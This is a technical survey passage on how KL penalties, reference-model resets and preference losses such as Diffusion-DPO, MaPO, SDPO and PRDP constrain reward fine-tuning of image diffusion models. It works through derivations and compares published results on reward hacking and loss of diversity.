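| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
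| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The penalty clearly slowed learning on the trained counts. The evidence that it blocks new behaviour is weaker, because the run with β = 0.01 did as well on ten and eleven objects as the run with no penalty.

A fixed reference should not prevent the model from reaching a high reward either. With a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, tilting at β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct image by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. If the base model got a prompt right once in a million attempts, the tilted model would get it right almost every time. Flow-GRPO also reached a GenEval score of 0.95 on this base model with β = 0.04, although Zheng and colleagues report that this took more than 5,000 training steps. In these experiments, the fixed reference seems only to have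 slowed training.

### Accumulated tilt

Suppose that training reaches its optimum, the developer makes the result the new reference model, and training starts again with the same β. The first round ends at the base distribution times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. The second round multiplies that by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After k rounds the distribution is

$$p^{(k)}(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}$$

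Zhu and colleagues call this accumulated tilting. It is the same distribution that a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier example of photographs and paintings, where paintings start at a probability of 0.1, five rounds at β = 0.5 give:

| Round | Equivalent β with a fixed reference | Probability of a painting | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
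|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.978 | 0.087 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.002 | 2.30 |

The fourth column shows the divergence a training program would normally log. It falls toward zero even as the model moves as far from the base model as the reward allows, so a developer who resets the reference must also log the divergence from the base model.

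With a fixed reference, β bounds the total drift. At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed the gain in reward, so for a reward between 0 and 1 the KL divergence is at most 1/β, here 2 nats. With resets, the model passes that limit in the third round. The problem is worse when the reward has no maximum, as in the Gaussian example used earlier to compare clipping with a KL penalty. There, a fixed reference with β = 0.5 stops the mean at a shift of 2. Five rounds with resets shift it by 10, for a divergence of 50 nats, and more rounds shift it further. Like clipping, a KL penalty with resets therefore limits only the speed of training.

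The penalty may not limit the speed by much. It has zero slope at the reference, so just after a reset the model moves as if there were no penalty. If the developer in the Gaussian example uses plain gradient ascent and resets the reference each time the model gets halfway to the round's optimum, the model drifts at 72% of the unpenalized speed.

*When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) gives an identity that shows where the extra tilt comes from. For any distribution p and any two references,

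$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) - \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\right]$$

Changing the reference adds a hidden reward equal to β times the log-ratio of the new reference to the old one. The paper applies this to guided and unguided versions of one base model. If the new reference is the optimum of the first round, the log-ratio is r/β minus a constant, so the hidden reward is r up to a constant. The second round therefore counts the proxy reward twice, including its errors.

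The formula also implies that an image with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability after any number of resets, and that two images with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. Resets make rare images common only if those images have higher rewards than the alternatives, and a smaller β would have the same effect.

In practice, resetting the reference model and lowering β can still give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared them on language models, using β/i in round i so that both methods had the same ideal optimum. Lowering β worked better than keeping it constant, and resets worked better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, while a weaker penalty toward the original model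 does not. Training for more steps between resets also improved the trade-off between divergence and a "gold" reward that stands in for true quality. This favours infrequent resets, but the evidence comes from text, where the reward models and their faults are different.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, accepts resetting the reference every 100 steps or so only for algorithms built around a moving reference. For other algorithms, it recommends keeping the base model as the reference and raising β or stopping earlier. *FewStepRL* (2026), which tunes image generators that sample in a few steps, also keeps the initial model as its reference throughout training.

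### The implicit penalty in DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT is an algorithm built around a moving reference. Its loss contains a penalty toward the previous version of the model, though the published formula doesn't show it as a separate term. The method generates images with the old model, converts their rewards to values r between 0 and 1, adds noise to the images and minimizes

$$r\,\|v_{\text{old}} + b\,u - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_{\text{old}} - b\,u - v\|^2, \qquad u = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$$

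Here v is the true velocity for the noised image and b is the strength setting. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$b^2\,\|u\|^2 \;-\; 2b\,(2r-1)\;u\cdot(v - v_{\text{old}}) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first term is the plain velocity penalty that many methods use in place of the path KL, measured from the old model. The second pushes the prediction toward images with r above one half and away from the others. Relative to the second term, the penalty's weight is proportional to b. (The published method also rescales each squared error by its own size, so the expansion is exact only for the unscaled loss.)

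Zhu and colleagues argue that if the old model stays fixed, the optimum is $p_{\text{old}}\,e^{2r/b}$, the reward-tilted distribution with β = b/2. The match is only approximate. For example, if b = 1 and a noisy state is equally likely to become an image with r = 1 or one with r = 0, their derivation multiplies its probability by $e^1 \approx 2.7$ relative to a state that always leads to r = 0. The exact tilted distribution multiplies it by the average of $e^2$ and 1, about 4.2. The two factors are close when the tilt is weak.

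As a rough guide, then, b = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5, as in the table above, and b = 0.1 to β = 0.05. Zheng and colleagues use both values and find that training is more stable near 1. After each round they move the old model's weights part of the way toward the new ones:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With η = 0, the new model replaces the old one completely, and training starts fast but then collapses, while with η = 0.9 it is stable but slow. They therefore start with a small η and raise it during the run. Zhu and colleagues point out that averaging slows the accumulation of tilt but does not bound it, because the reference still moves toward the current model.

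### A moving reference and a fixed one together

Zhu and colleagues' centered reward distillation keeps a moving reference model and adds a fixed one. The trained model's implicit reward is a scaled log-ratio to the moving reference. Training makes differences in this reward between images for the same prompt match the differences in their proxy reward. Taking differences cancels the unknown constant β log Z, which is the same for every image of one prompt.

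The reference model moves during training because log-ratios to a distant model become noisy. If it follows the trained model too closely, the log-ratio and the training signal both shrink toward zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate images with one averaged copy of the model and measure the log-ratio against another copy that moves more slowly. When they let the reference move quickly on the text-rendering task, the reward rose sooner, but the divergence from the base model became large and unstable, and the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds.

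To stop long-run drift, they add a penalty toward the guided base model, which never moves. An idealized version shows why this works. Let each round maximize the reward minus two KL penalties, one with coefficient $\beta_{\text{old}}$ toward the last round's result and one with coefficient $\beta_{\text{fix}}$ toward the base model. If the result of round k is the base distribution times $e^{c_k r}$, then

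$$c_{k+1} = \frac{\beta_{\text{old}}\,c_k + 1}{\beta_{\text{old}} + \beta_{\text{fix}}}$$

This sequence settles at $c = 1/\beta_{\text{fix}}$, a limit determined by the fixed reference. The moving reference affects only how many rounds it takes to get there. In the example of photographs and paintings, with both coefficients at 0.5, the probability of a painting approaches 0.45.

The real method only approximates this, but it did well on GenEval, scoring 0.93. Its HPSv2.1 score on unrelated prompts was 0.284, compared with 0.279 for the guided base model. In the same comparison, DiffusionNFT scored 0.92 on GenEval and 0.253 on HPSv2.1. Some of that advantage must come from the guidance in the fixed reference.

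### How GARDO chooses what to penalize

GARDO copies the current model into the reference whenever the measured divergence exceeds 0.0001, and at least once every 100 steps. It keeps no permanent reference, and a run of 2,000 steps includes at least about 20 resets. If the code averages the divergence over the 65,536 coordinates of the latent image, as Flow-GRPO's appears to, the 0.0001 threshold corresponds to 6.6 nats per sampling step.

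Between resets, the method applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. To compute uncertainty, it ranks each image against the others in its batch by the proxy reward and by two auxiliary scores that it does not train on, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy minus the average share it beats on the auxiliary scores. For example, if the proxy is text accuracy, an image with garbled texture that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% on the other two scores has an uncertainty of 0.75 and receives the penalty.

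The gate works only if the auxiliary scores are right where the proxy is wrong. If both auxiliary models score an artefact as highly as the proxy does, the uncertainty is near zero and the image goes unpenalized. The gate is therefore most likely to work for text rendering and object counting, where the proxy uses a letter-matching or object-detection rule that neither auxiliary score shares, and least likely to work when the proxy is another preference model. However, He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a preference model like ImageReward, and report better held-out scores than Flow-GRPO, though they give those results only as charts.

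The gate also cannot detect a loss of variety, because all three scores rate one image at a time. The penalty does not apply directly to the rest of the batch, so equally good images are no longer guaranteed to keep their base-model proportions.

GARDO is supposed to penalize a larger share of samples when uncertainty rises. It increases the share by a tenth if the batch's mean uncertainty exceeds every value from the last 20 epochs, and reduces it by a tenth if the mean falls below all of them. This can't work as intended with the published formula, because in any batch without ties, each scorer's rankings have the same average, so the mean uncertainty is zero no matter how wrong the proxy is. The mean changes only with the number of tied scores. As more images reach the maximum text or GenEval score, ties in the proxy lower the mean, and the penalized share tends to shrink.

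To preserve diversity, GARDO also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to the most similar image in its group, measured with features from the vision model DINOv3. Near-duplicates of a good image therefore get little advantage, and bad images are not rewarded for being unusual. The GARDO paper describes this as amplifying the advantage of diverse images, but the typical distance between images in its experiments is about 0.2. Unless the code rescales the distance, the multiplication shrinks nearly all positive advantages and leaves the negative ones at full size.

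In a toy experiment, He and colleagues tuned a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, several of them with high rewards. A large KL coefficient kept the reward from rising, and a small one made the model collapse onto a few clusters. Full GARDO reached the maximum reward and covered every high-reward cluster, including one with a tenth of the others' density under the base model. Training with the diversity term alone also reached that cluster. This fits the theory, since resets preserve the density ratio between clusters with equal rewards.

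### GARDO's results

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore, HPSv3 (a newer preference model) and diversity are measured on DrawBench prompts. Diversity is the average DINOv3 distance between images for the same prompt, multiplied by 100. The GRPO rows omit the division by the group's standard deviation, a change that He and colleagues found slightly reduces reward hacking.

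| Training reward | Method | Steps | Task score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Untuned | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | GRPO, β = 0 | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| | GRPO, β = 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| | Gate and resets only | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| | Full GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
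| Text rendering | Untuned | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | GRPO, β = 0 | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| | GRPO, β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| | Gate and resets only | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| | Full GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| | Full GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

GARDO is much better than training without a penalty. At the same GenEval score, it recovers most of the HPSv3 score that unpenalized training loses, and its diversity term raises diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the untuned model. However, the method trains on distances between the same DINOv3 features that the diversity score uses, which makes the diversity gain less impressive.

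GARDO is harder to compare with an ordinary fixed penalty, which gave higher PickScore and HPSv3 values on both tasks but a lower task score after the same number of steps. On GenEval, GARDO's HPSv3 is below the untuned model's. He et al. also report aesthetic and ImageReward scores as unseen metrics, on which GARDO roughly matches or exceeds the untuned model. But GARDO uses those two scorers to choose which images to penalize, so they are not fully held out.

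GARDO's experiments with DiffusionNFT come closer to a comparison at equal reward. With a fixed penalty of 0.04, DiffusionNFT took 1,200 steps to reach a GenEval score of 0.90, with an HPSv3 of 10.04 and a diversity of 13.70. GARDO reached 0.95 in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 12.17 and a diversity of 14.57. Without an explicit penalty, DiffusionNFT reached 0.94, but its HPSv3 was 5.66 and its diversity 11.78, so its implicit regularization toward the previous model did not prevent reward hacking. All three fine-tuned models lost at least a third of the untuned model's diversity.

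None of the experiments separates the effect of the gate from that of the resets. Penalizing a tenth of the images at β = 0.04 is, on average, as strong as penalizing all of them at β = 0.004, so some of GARDO's speed may come from a weaker penalty. He and colleagues ran no control that penalized all the images at 0.004 or a random tenth of them at 0.04. In the longer text-rendering run, ClipScore doesn't change as the reward rises, but every other held-out measure declines slightly. Accumulated tilt would produce such a decline, although one run can't establish the cause.

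GARDO has little independent support. The survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues lists it among the remedies for reward hacking but adds no new test of it. The survey also describes GARDO's reference update as a moving average, whereas GARDO copies the current weights directly into the reference model.

### Penalizing in proportion to the reward

Zhu and colleagues cite GARDO in support of a simpler rule. They multiply the fixed penalty's coefficient by the image's raw reward, which is between 0 and 1, so an image with no correct letters gets no penalty and a perfect one gets the full penalty. They reason that a low-scoring image needs a large correction, while a high-scoring one gains little from further change and may already exploit a fault in the scorer.

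This rule needs no auxiliary models, but it does not distinguish deserved high scores from false ones. It may act mainly as a schedule that strengthens the penalty during training. Unguided Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with a text accuracy of 0.12 and the tuned model ends at 0.92, so with a nominal coefficient of 0.1, the average penalty coefficient rises from about 0.012 to 0.092. Resetting the reference model instead loosens the restraint as the reward rises.

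In the ablation by Zhu and colleagues, the adaptive coefficient sped up training with little visible loss of image quality. They also added it to DiffusionNFT, where it made blank white backgrounds less common while the GenEval score stayed high. Both findings about image quality are based on sample images.

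## The KL penalty built into Diffusion-DPO and related objectives

Diffusion-DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images. Wallace and colleagues derived its loss from the same KL-regularized objective that the reinforcement learning methods use, so the loss contains β and a reference model but no separate KL term. In practice, the loss restrains the model much less than this derivation suggests.

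### From preference pairs to denoising errors

The derivation starts from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution p*, solved for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice gives the probability that a person prefers image $x^+$ to image $x^-$ as $\sigma(r(x^+) - r(x^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both images share a prompt, so log Z cancels. DPO (direct preference optimization), a method for language models, replaces p* with the tuned model and maximizes the probability of the recorded choices:

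$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right)$$

A diffusion model cannot compute these image probabilities. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, retrace how Diffusion-DPO gets around this, which takes four approximations:

1. Whole sampling paths replace images, so the objective penalizes the path KL. The log-ratio for an image becomes an average over the paths by which the tuned model could have reached it.
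2. Noised copies of the image replace those paths, because nobody can sample the tuned model's paths to a given image. The copies match the paths only if the sampler exactly reverses the noising process.
3. One random noise level replaces the sum over all T steps. Since −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the new loss an upper bound on the old one.
4. A constant replaces the weight $\omega_k$ that the Gaussian formula gives each step.

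After the second approximation, the log-ratio of a step depends only on how well each network predicts the noise ε added to the image. Let δ be the change in squared error from the reference model to the tuned model:

$$\delta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_k\,[\delta(x^+) - \delta(x^-)]\big)$$

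Each update runs both networks on two noised images. For flow models, the loss uses velocity errors instead of noise errors. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using this version to train a large flow model on the best and worst of several images per prompt.

### Why β is in the thousands

Published values of β for this loss are usually between 1,000 and 5,000. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as a typical value of the whole coefficient $\beta T\omega$, with T equal to 1,000. But $\omega_k$ is small when there are many steps. At the middle step of Stable Diffusion 1.5's schedule, it is about 0.0033, so $T\omega_k$ is only about 3.3.

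Averaging the error over coordinates probably explains most of the coefficient's size. Kang and colleagues plot denoising losses below 1, whereas a sum over the 16,384 latent coordinates would usually be in the thousands. If the code uses the average, a coefficient of 2,500 equals 2,500/16,384 = 0.15 on the summed error. Dividing by 3.3 gives a β of about 0.05.

That is a weak penalty. If people prefer one image to another 73% of the time, the images' rewards differ by 1. The optimum at β = 0.05 then multiplies the probability ratio of the two images by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million.

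### Both images can become less likely

The KL penalty in the original objective is an average over images that the tuned model generates. Diffusion-DPO's loss covers only a fixed set of pairs, and within each pair it depends only on the difference $\delta(x^+) - \delta(x^-)$. If the error rises by the same amount on both images, the loss does not change. With unlimited data, the differences between all pairs of images would determine the whole distribution, because probabilities must sum to one. With a finite dataset, the tuned model can assign less probability to both images in every pair and more to images that appear in no pair.

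Suppose the coefficient is 2,500 and the base model has an average squared error of 0.1 on both images:

| | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.693 |
| Preferred better, rejected worse | 0.0998 | 0.1002 | 0.313 |
| Both worse, same margin | 0.1098 | 0.1102 | 0.313 |
| Both worse, wider margin | 0.1100 | 0.1120 | 0.007 |

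The last row has by far the lowest loss, although the error on the preferred image has risen by 10%. With the middle step's weight, an increase this large at every noise level would lower the estimated log-probability of the preferred image by more than 500 nats.

The labels can further weaken the KL regularization. If 73% of people prefer one image but the dataset records only a single vote, the loss keeps falling as the model's margin grows, for any positive β. The optimum in the derivation is finite only when the dataset contains votes in their true proportions.

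Li and colleagues show that the Diffusion-DPO gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the preferred image minus the one for the rejected image, with both terms multiplied by the same weight. Training can reduce the error on the preferred image only a little, because even a perfect network cannot fully predict random noise. The error on the rejected image has no upper limit, and its gradient grows with the error. Since both images share a prompt, an update that worsens the model's prediction for one is likely to worsen it for the other.

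Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Diffusion-SDPO*. Over 2,000 training steps, the margin widened as intended, but the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images both tended to rise. In longer runs, PickScore and HPSv2 rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed saturated colours and texture artefacts. The rise in both errors shows that the loss need not improve denoising on either kind of image, although *Inversion-DPO* (2025) describes it as improving denoising more on preferred images than on rejected ones.

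The same failure occurs in language models, where researchers call it likelihood displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies that attribute it to preference pairs with similar responses. If so, choosing the best and worst of several images, as Qwen-Image's developers do, should help by making the two images in each pair less alike, though the Qwen-Image report does not test this.

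Another line of work changes the direction of the divergence. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that DPO's loss corresponds to the forward divergence KL(p*‖p), while the regularized objective minimizes the reverse, KL(p‖p*). The forward divergence mainly penalizes a model for missing images that the target contains, and the reverse mainly for producing images that the target lacks. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (DMPO, 2025) therefore switches to the reverse. In its toy experiment, the tuned model concentrates on the dominant cluster of a Gaussian mixture, which may improve accuracy but suggests lower diversity. Fu and colleagues found that the error on the preferred image drifted upward under DMPO too.

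### Updating the reference during preference training

Kang and colleagues think Diffusion-DPO has the opposite problem and keeps the model too close to the base model to find better solutions. They replace the reference model with the current model every 16, 32 or 64 steps. This removes the fixed reference, as in online training, and the images degraded without a further limit.

An approximate KL divergence between the reference and the base model measures the change. When the reference was updated every 32 steps, this divergence and the preference margin both grew throughout the 1,000 training steps shown. Under ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the tuned model's divergence from the base stayed comparatively small.

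This measure is the rise in denoising error on preferred images, weighted by step, rather than a true KL divergence, because the derivation replaces the model's own samples with noised copies of preferred images from the dataset. The sign flips partway through the derivation, but the final form fits the paper's account of growing prediction errors. The measure would be negative if the reference had become better at modelling the preferred images, whereas a KL divergence is never negative. The rising curve is therefore further evidence that preferred images become less likely as the margin grows.

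The regularizer stops updating the reference once this measure passes 0.005 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 0.002 on SDXL, and training continues against the frozen reference. This limits how far the reference can move, but the tuned model can still drift from the reference as far as Diffusion-DPO's loss allows.

The paper illustrates the idea with a schematic curve, in which the preference score rises with divergence, peaks at an optimal threshold and then falls. The supporting data come from experiments that varied the update period. Without the regularizer, frequent updates caused PickScore to drop sharply, but the regularized method beat Diffusion-DPO at all three periods.

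An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compares other ways to move further from the base model. The full method also trains more often on the noisier steps and gives them more weight.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, β = 5,000 | 21.36 | 27.19 | 5.53 | 0.32 |
| β reduced to 1,000 | 21.26 | 27.16 | 5.55 | 0.23 |
| Learning rate raised from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 19.75 | 24.95 | 4.79 | -0.39 |
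| Reference reset to the base model at the threshold | 21.50 | 27.16 | 5.57 | 0.38 |
| Full method | 21.93 | 27.84 | 5.75 | 0.65 |

Dividing β by five changed little, while multiplying the learning rate by five ruined the model. This suggests that the tiny learning rate does more than β to keep the model close to the base model. But the test does not isolate the penalty, because β also scales the gradient. Li and colleagues criticize this double role and say that such large coefficients force developers to use tiny learning rates.

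Averaged over five automatic scores, none of which measures diversity, the full method's images beat Diffusion-DPO's in 67–70% of comparisons using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 61% using SDXL. One of the scorers, PickScore, was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the human preference dataset that also supplied the training pairs, so it is not fully held out.

### MaPO

MaPO (margin-aware preference optimization) has no reference model. Hong, Paul and colleagues argue in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) that a reference hinders tuning when the preferred images are in a style that the base model rarely produces. Suppose the base model's log-probability is 100 nats lower for a preferred cartoon than for a rejected photograph. If tuning reduces the gap to 90 nats, the Diffusion-DPO margin is 10 nats in favour of the cartoon, although the model still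 strongly favours the photograph.

MaPO's loss adds a margin term to the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image:

$$e(x^+) - \beta\log\sigma\big(T\,[\phi(x^+) - \phi(x^-)]\big), \qquad \phi(x) = \frac{e(x)}{\exp(e(x)) - 1}$$

Here e is the tuned model's denoising error (the paper weights it by noise level inside φ), and β sets the strength of the margin term, not of a KL penalty. The first term now penalizes the model when both errors grow.

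Hong and colleagues chose φ so that its exponential decay would keep training from suppressing rejected images too much. For errors between 0 and 0.5, however, φ is almost linear, with a slope between −0.50 and −0.42. If the errors are averages over coordinates, most of the protection against oversuppression must therefore come from the ordinary denoising loss.

They tested the argument by tuning SDXL on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred images were cartoons or pixel art and the rejected ones were realistic. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred MaPO to both Diffusion-DPO and plain fine-tuning on the preferred images in at least 73% of cartoon comparisons and nearly all pixel-art comparisons. Diffusion-DPO also failed to learn the cartoon style well at β = 50, 500 and 1,000, which also suggests that β was not the main obstacle.

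On a million general preference pairs, MaPO and Diffusion-DPO scored similarly. MaPO got 6.17 on aesthetics and 22.5 on PickScore, compared with 6.03 and 22.7 for Diffusion-DPO. The most useful evidence is a public ranking of 25 models by anonymous voters in June 2024, which placed MaPO 7th, untuned SDXL 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th. MaPO also took 14.5% less time to train than Diffusion-DPO and used 17.5% less peak memory, not counting the memory for the model itself.

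Good results on SDXL therefore don't require a reference model. But MaPO keeps the model close to the preferred images in the dataset instead of the base model, so its loss does nothing to preserve abilities or styles that those images don't cover.

### Protecting the preferred image

Fu and colleagues keep Diffusion-DPO's reference and reduce the influence of the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two denoising errors. If λ scales the rejected image's gradient, a small step of size η changes the error on the preferred image by about

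$$-\eta\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \lambda\,g^+\!\cdot g^-\big)$$

For example, if $\|g^+\|^2 = 1$ and $g^+\cdot g^- = 2$, the standard setting λ = 1 raises the error by η. Any λ below 0.5 lowers it. Their method, SDPO, uses

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^+\|^2}{g^+\cdot g^-}$$

and keeps λ between 0 and 1, with λ = 1 if the dot product is zero or negative. The safety margin μ is 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gives λ = 0.05 in this example.

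Computing exact gradients with respect to the weights would increase training time by about 72%, so SDPO uses gradients with respect to the network's output, which require almost no extra computation. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately, and μ provides a margin for error.

The table gives scores on HPSv2's prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100.

| Base model | Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
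|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untuned | 20.88 | 0.2697 | -0.05 |
| | Fine-tuning on preferred images | 21.68 | 0.2838 | 0.66 |
| | MaPO | 21.24 | 0.2760 | 0.33 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.2743 | 0.17 |
| | Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 21.74 | 0.2827 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | Untuned | 22.90 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
| | Fine-tuning on preferred images | 22.28 | 0.2883 | 0.85 |
| | MaPO | 22.93 | 0.2934 | 0.97 |
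| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
| | Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 23.08 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDPO does about as well as fine-tuning on the preferred images alone. This makes sense because μ = 0.9 removes most of the rejected image's influence whenever the two gradients align. Fine-tuning on the preferred images also helps this older model because many of them are better than its own output. On SDXL, the same fine-tuning makes the model worse, while SDPO slightly improves on Diffusion-DPO, so the rejected images are still useful there.

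Fu and colleagues also tested Ovis-U1, a more recent model with 3.6 billion parameters. Diffusion-DPO raised its HPSv2 score from 0.2986 to 0.2997, and SDPO raised it to 0.3082, with no loss on GenEval. All these results are automatic scores for individual images. SDPO protects the preferred image in each training pair, but it doesn't limit changes to the rest of the model's output.

*Linear-DPO* addresses how early updates fade in Diffusion-DPO, where the weight on both gradients falls from half its maximum to less than 1% of it once the input to σ reaches 5. Li and colleagues consider this too early for image models, which need many small updates to refine details. They replace the sigmoid weight with a linear one that never falls below a small positive value, and use a moving average of the tuned model as the reference. They report better results than earlier variants on Stable Diffusion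 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But the new weight still applies equally to both images, so it does not prevent their errors from rising together. Updates also never stop, and no fixed reference limits the total drift.

### Regressing reward differences

*PRDP* uses a numerical reward instead of preference labels, which gives the margin a finite target. For two sampling paths $\tau^a$ and $\tau^b$ from the same prompt, the method minimizes

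$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^a)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^b)} - \frac{r(x_0^a) - r(x_0^b)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

If the rewards differ by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the log-ratios should differ by 5 nats. A difference of 8 nats gives the same loss as a difference of 2, whereas Diffusion-DPO's loss would keep falling as the difference grew. The paper proves that its own loss is zero for all pairs of paths only at the reward-tilted distribution over paths. Since the DDPM sampler used in the experiments is nearly memoryless, a model can in principle come close to that optimum.

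PRDP generates its own sampling paths and can compute their probabilities exactly, so it also avoids replacing those paths with noised images. The paths come from a recent version of the tuned model, so if training moves probability to a new kind of image, images of that kind soon enter the loss. With the same number of reward evaluations, training on fresh images took about 10 of its 100 epochs to match the final score of training on a fixed set of images from the base model.

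These advantages require much more computation than Diffusion-DPO, since the developer must generate images throughout training. PRDP also clips the change in each step's log-ratio, because training was unstable without this. When used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score on those prompts from 0.269 to 0.318, while DDPO lowered it to 0.246. The PRDP paper suggests that DDPO may have failed because it saw each prompt only about five times, too few to estimate the prompt's average reward.

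The PRDP paper tested the KL penalty by tuning the same model on the LAION aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals, and training lasted 250 epochs with 512 images each. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, learned to make nearly the same picture for every animal. PRDP with a KL weight of β = 0.1 failed in the same way and reached an even higher aesthetic score. As β increased, PickScore and HPSv2, which were not used as training rewards, recovered. At β = 10, the images still matched their prompts and scored much higher on aesthetics than the base model's images.

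PRDP's own runs are better evidence for the penalty than the comparison with DDPO, because they differ only in β. They show that a strong enough penalty can prevent this kind of reward hacking, at least on an older model and on the prompts used in training. The test measures whether different prompts still give different pictures, but not whether different seeds do.

The value of 10 does not carry over to other methods. PRDP's published code averages the log-ratios over 50 sampling steps, so a nominal β of 10 is equivalent to a β of at most 0.2 on the full path KL, and less if the code also averages over latent coordinates. PRDP's main experiments used preference scores as rewards and set β between 0.000003 and 0.00003, so they had almost no KL penalty.

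## Adding the original denoising loss

MaPO's loss includes the ordinary denoising loss on preferred images, which helps keep training from making those images less likely. The same idea works with a numerical reward. At each update, the developer adds noise to some stored images, computes the denoising loss on them as in pretraining, and trains the network on this loss combined with the reward term. The images can be real, or the base model can generate them before tuning starts.

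### Forward and reverse KL

Most KL penalties in reward tuning approximate the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$, which is an average over the tuned model's own images. The denoising loss bounds the forward KL, an average over the stored images:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p_{\text{data}}(x_0)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p_\theta(x_0)]$$

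The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The second is large when the tuned model gives the stored images a low probability. It is bounded above by a weighted sum of denoising errors plus a constant. Training code usually drops the weights, which keeps the same ideal minimum but means the loss is no longer an exact bound.

The stored images come from the base model. To see what each divergence penalizes, suppose this model generates photographs and paintings equally often and produces an artefact once in a million images.

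| Model | Photographs | Paintings | Artefacts | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost no paintings | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| Frequent artefacts | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.11 |

If the paintings disappeared completely, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would be log 2, or 0.69. If the base model never made the artefact, the reverse KL of the last model would be infinite, while its forward KL would still be 0.11. Penalizing the forward KL therefore preserves variety, and penalizing the reverse KL discourages images that the base model would not make.

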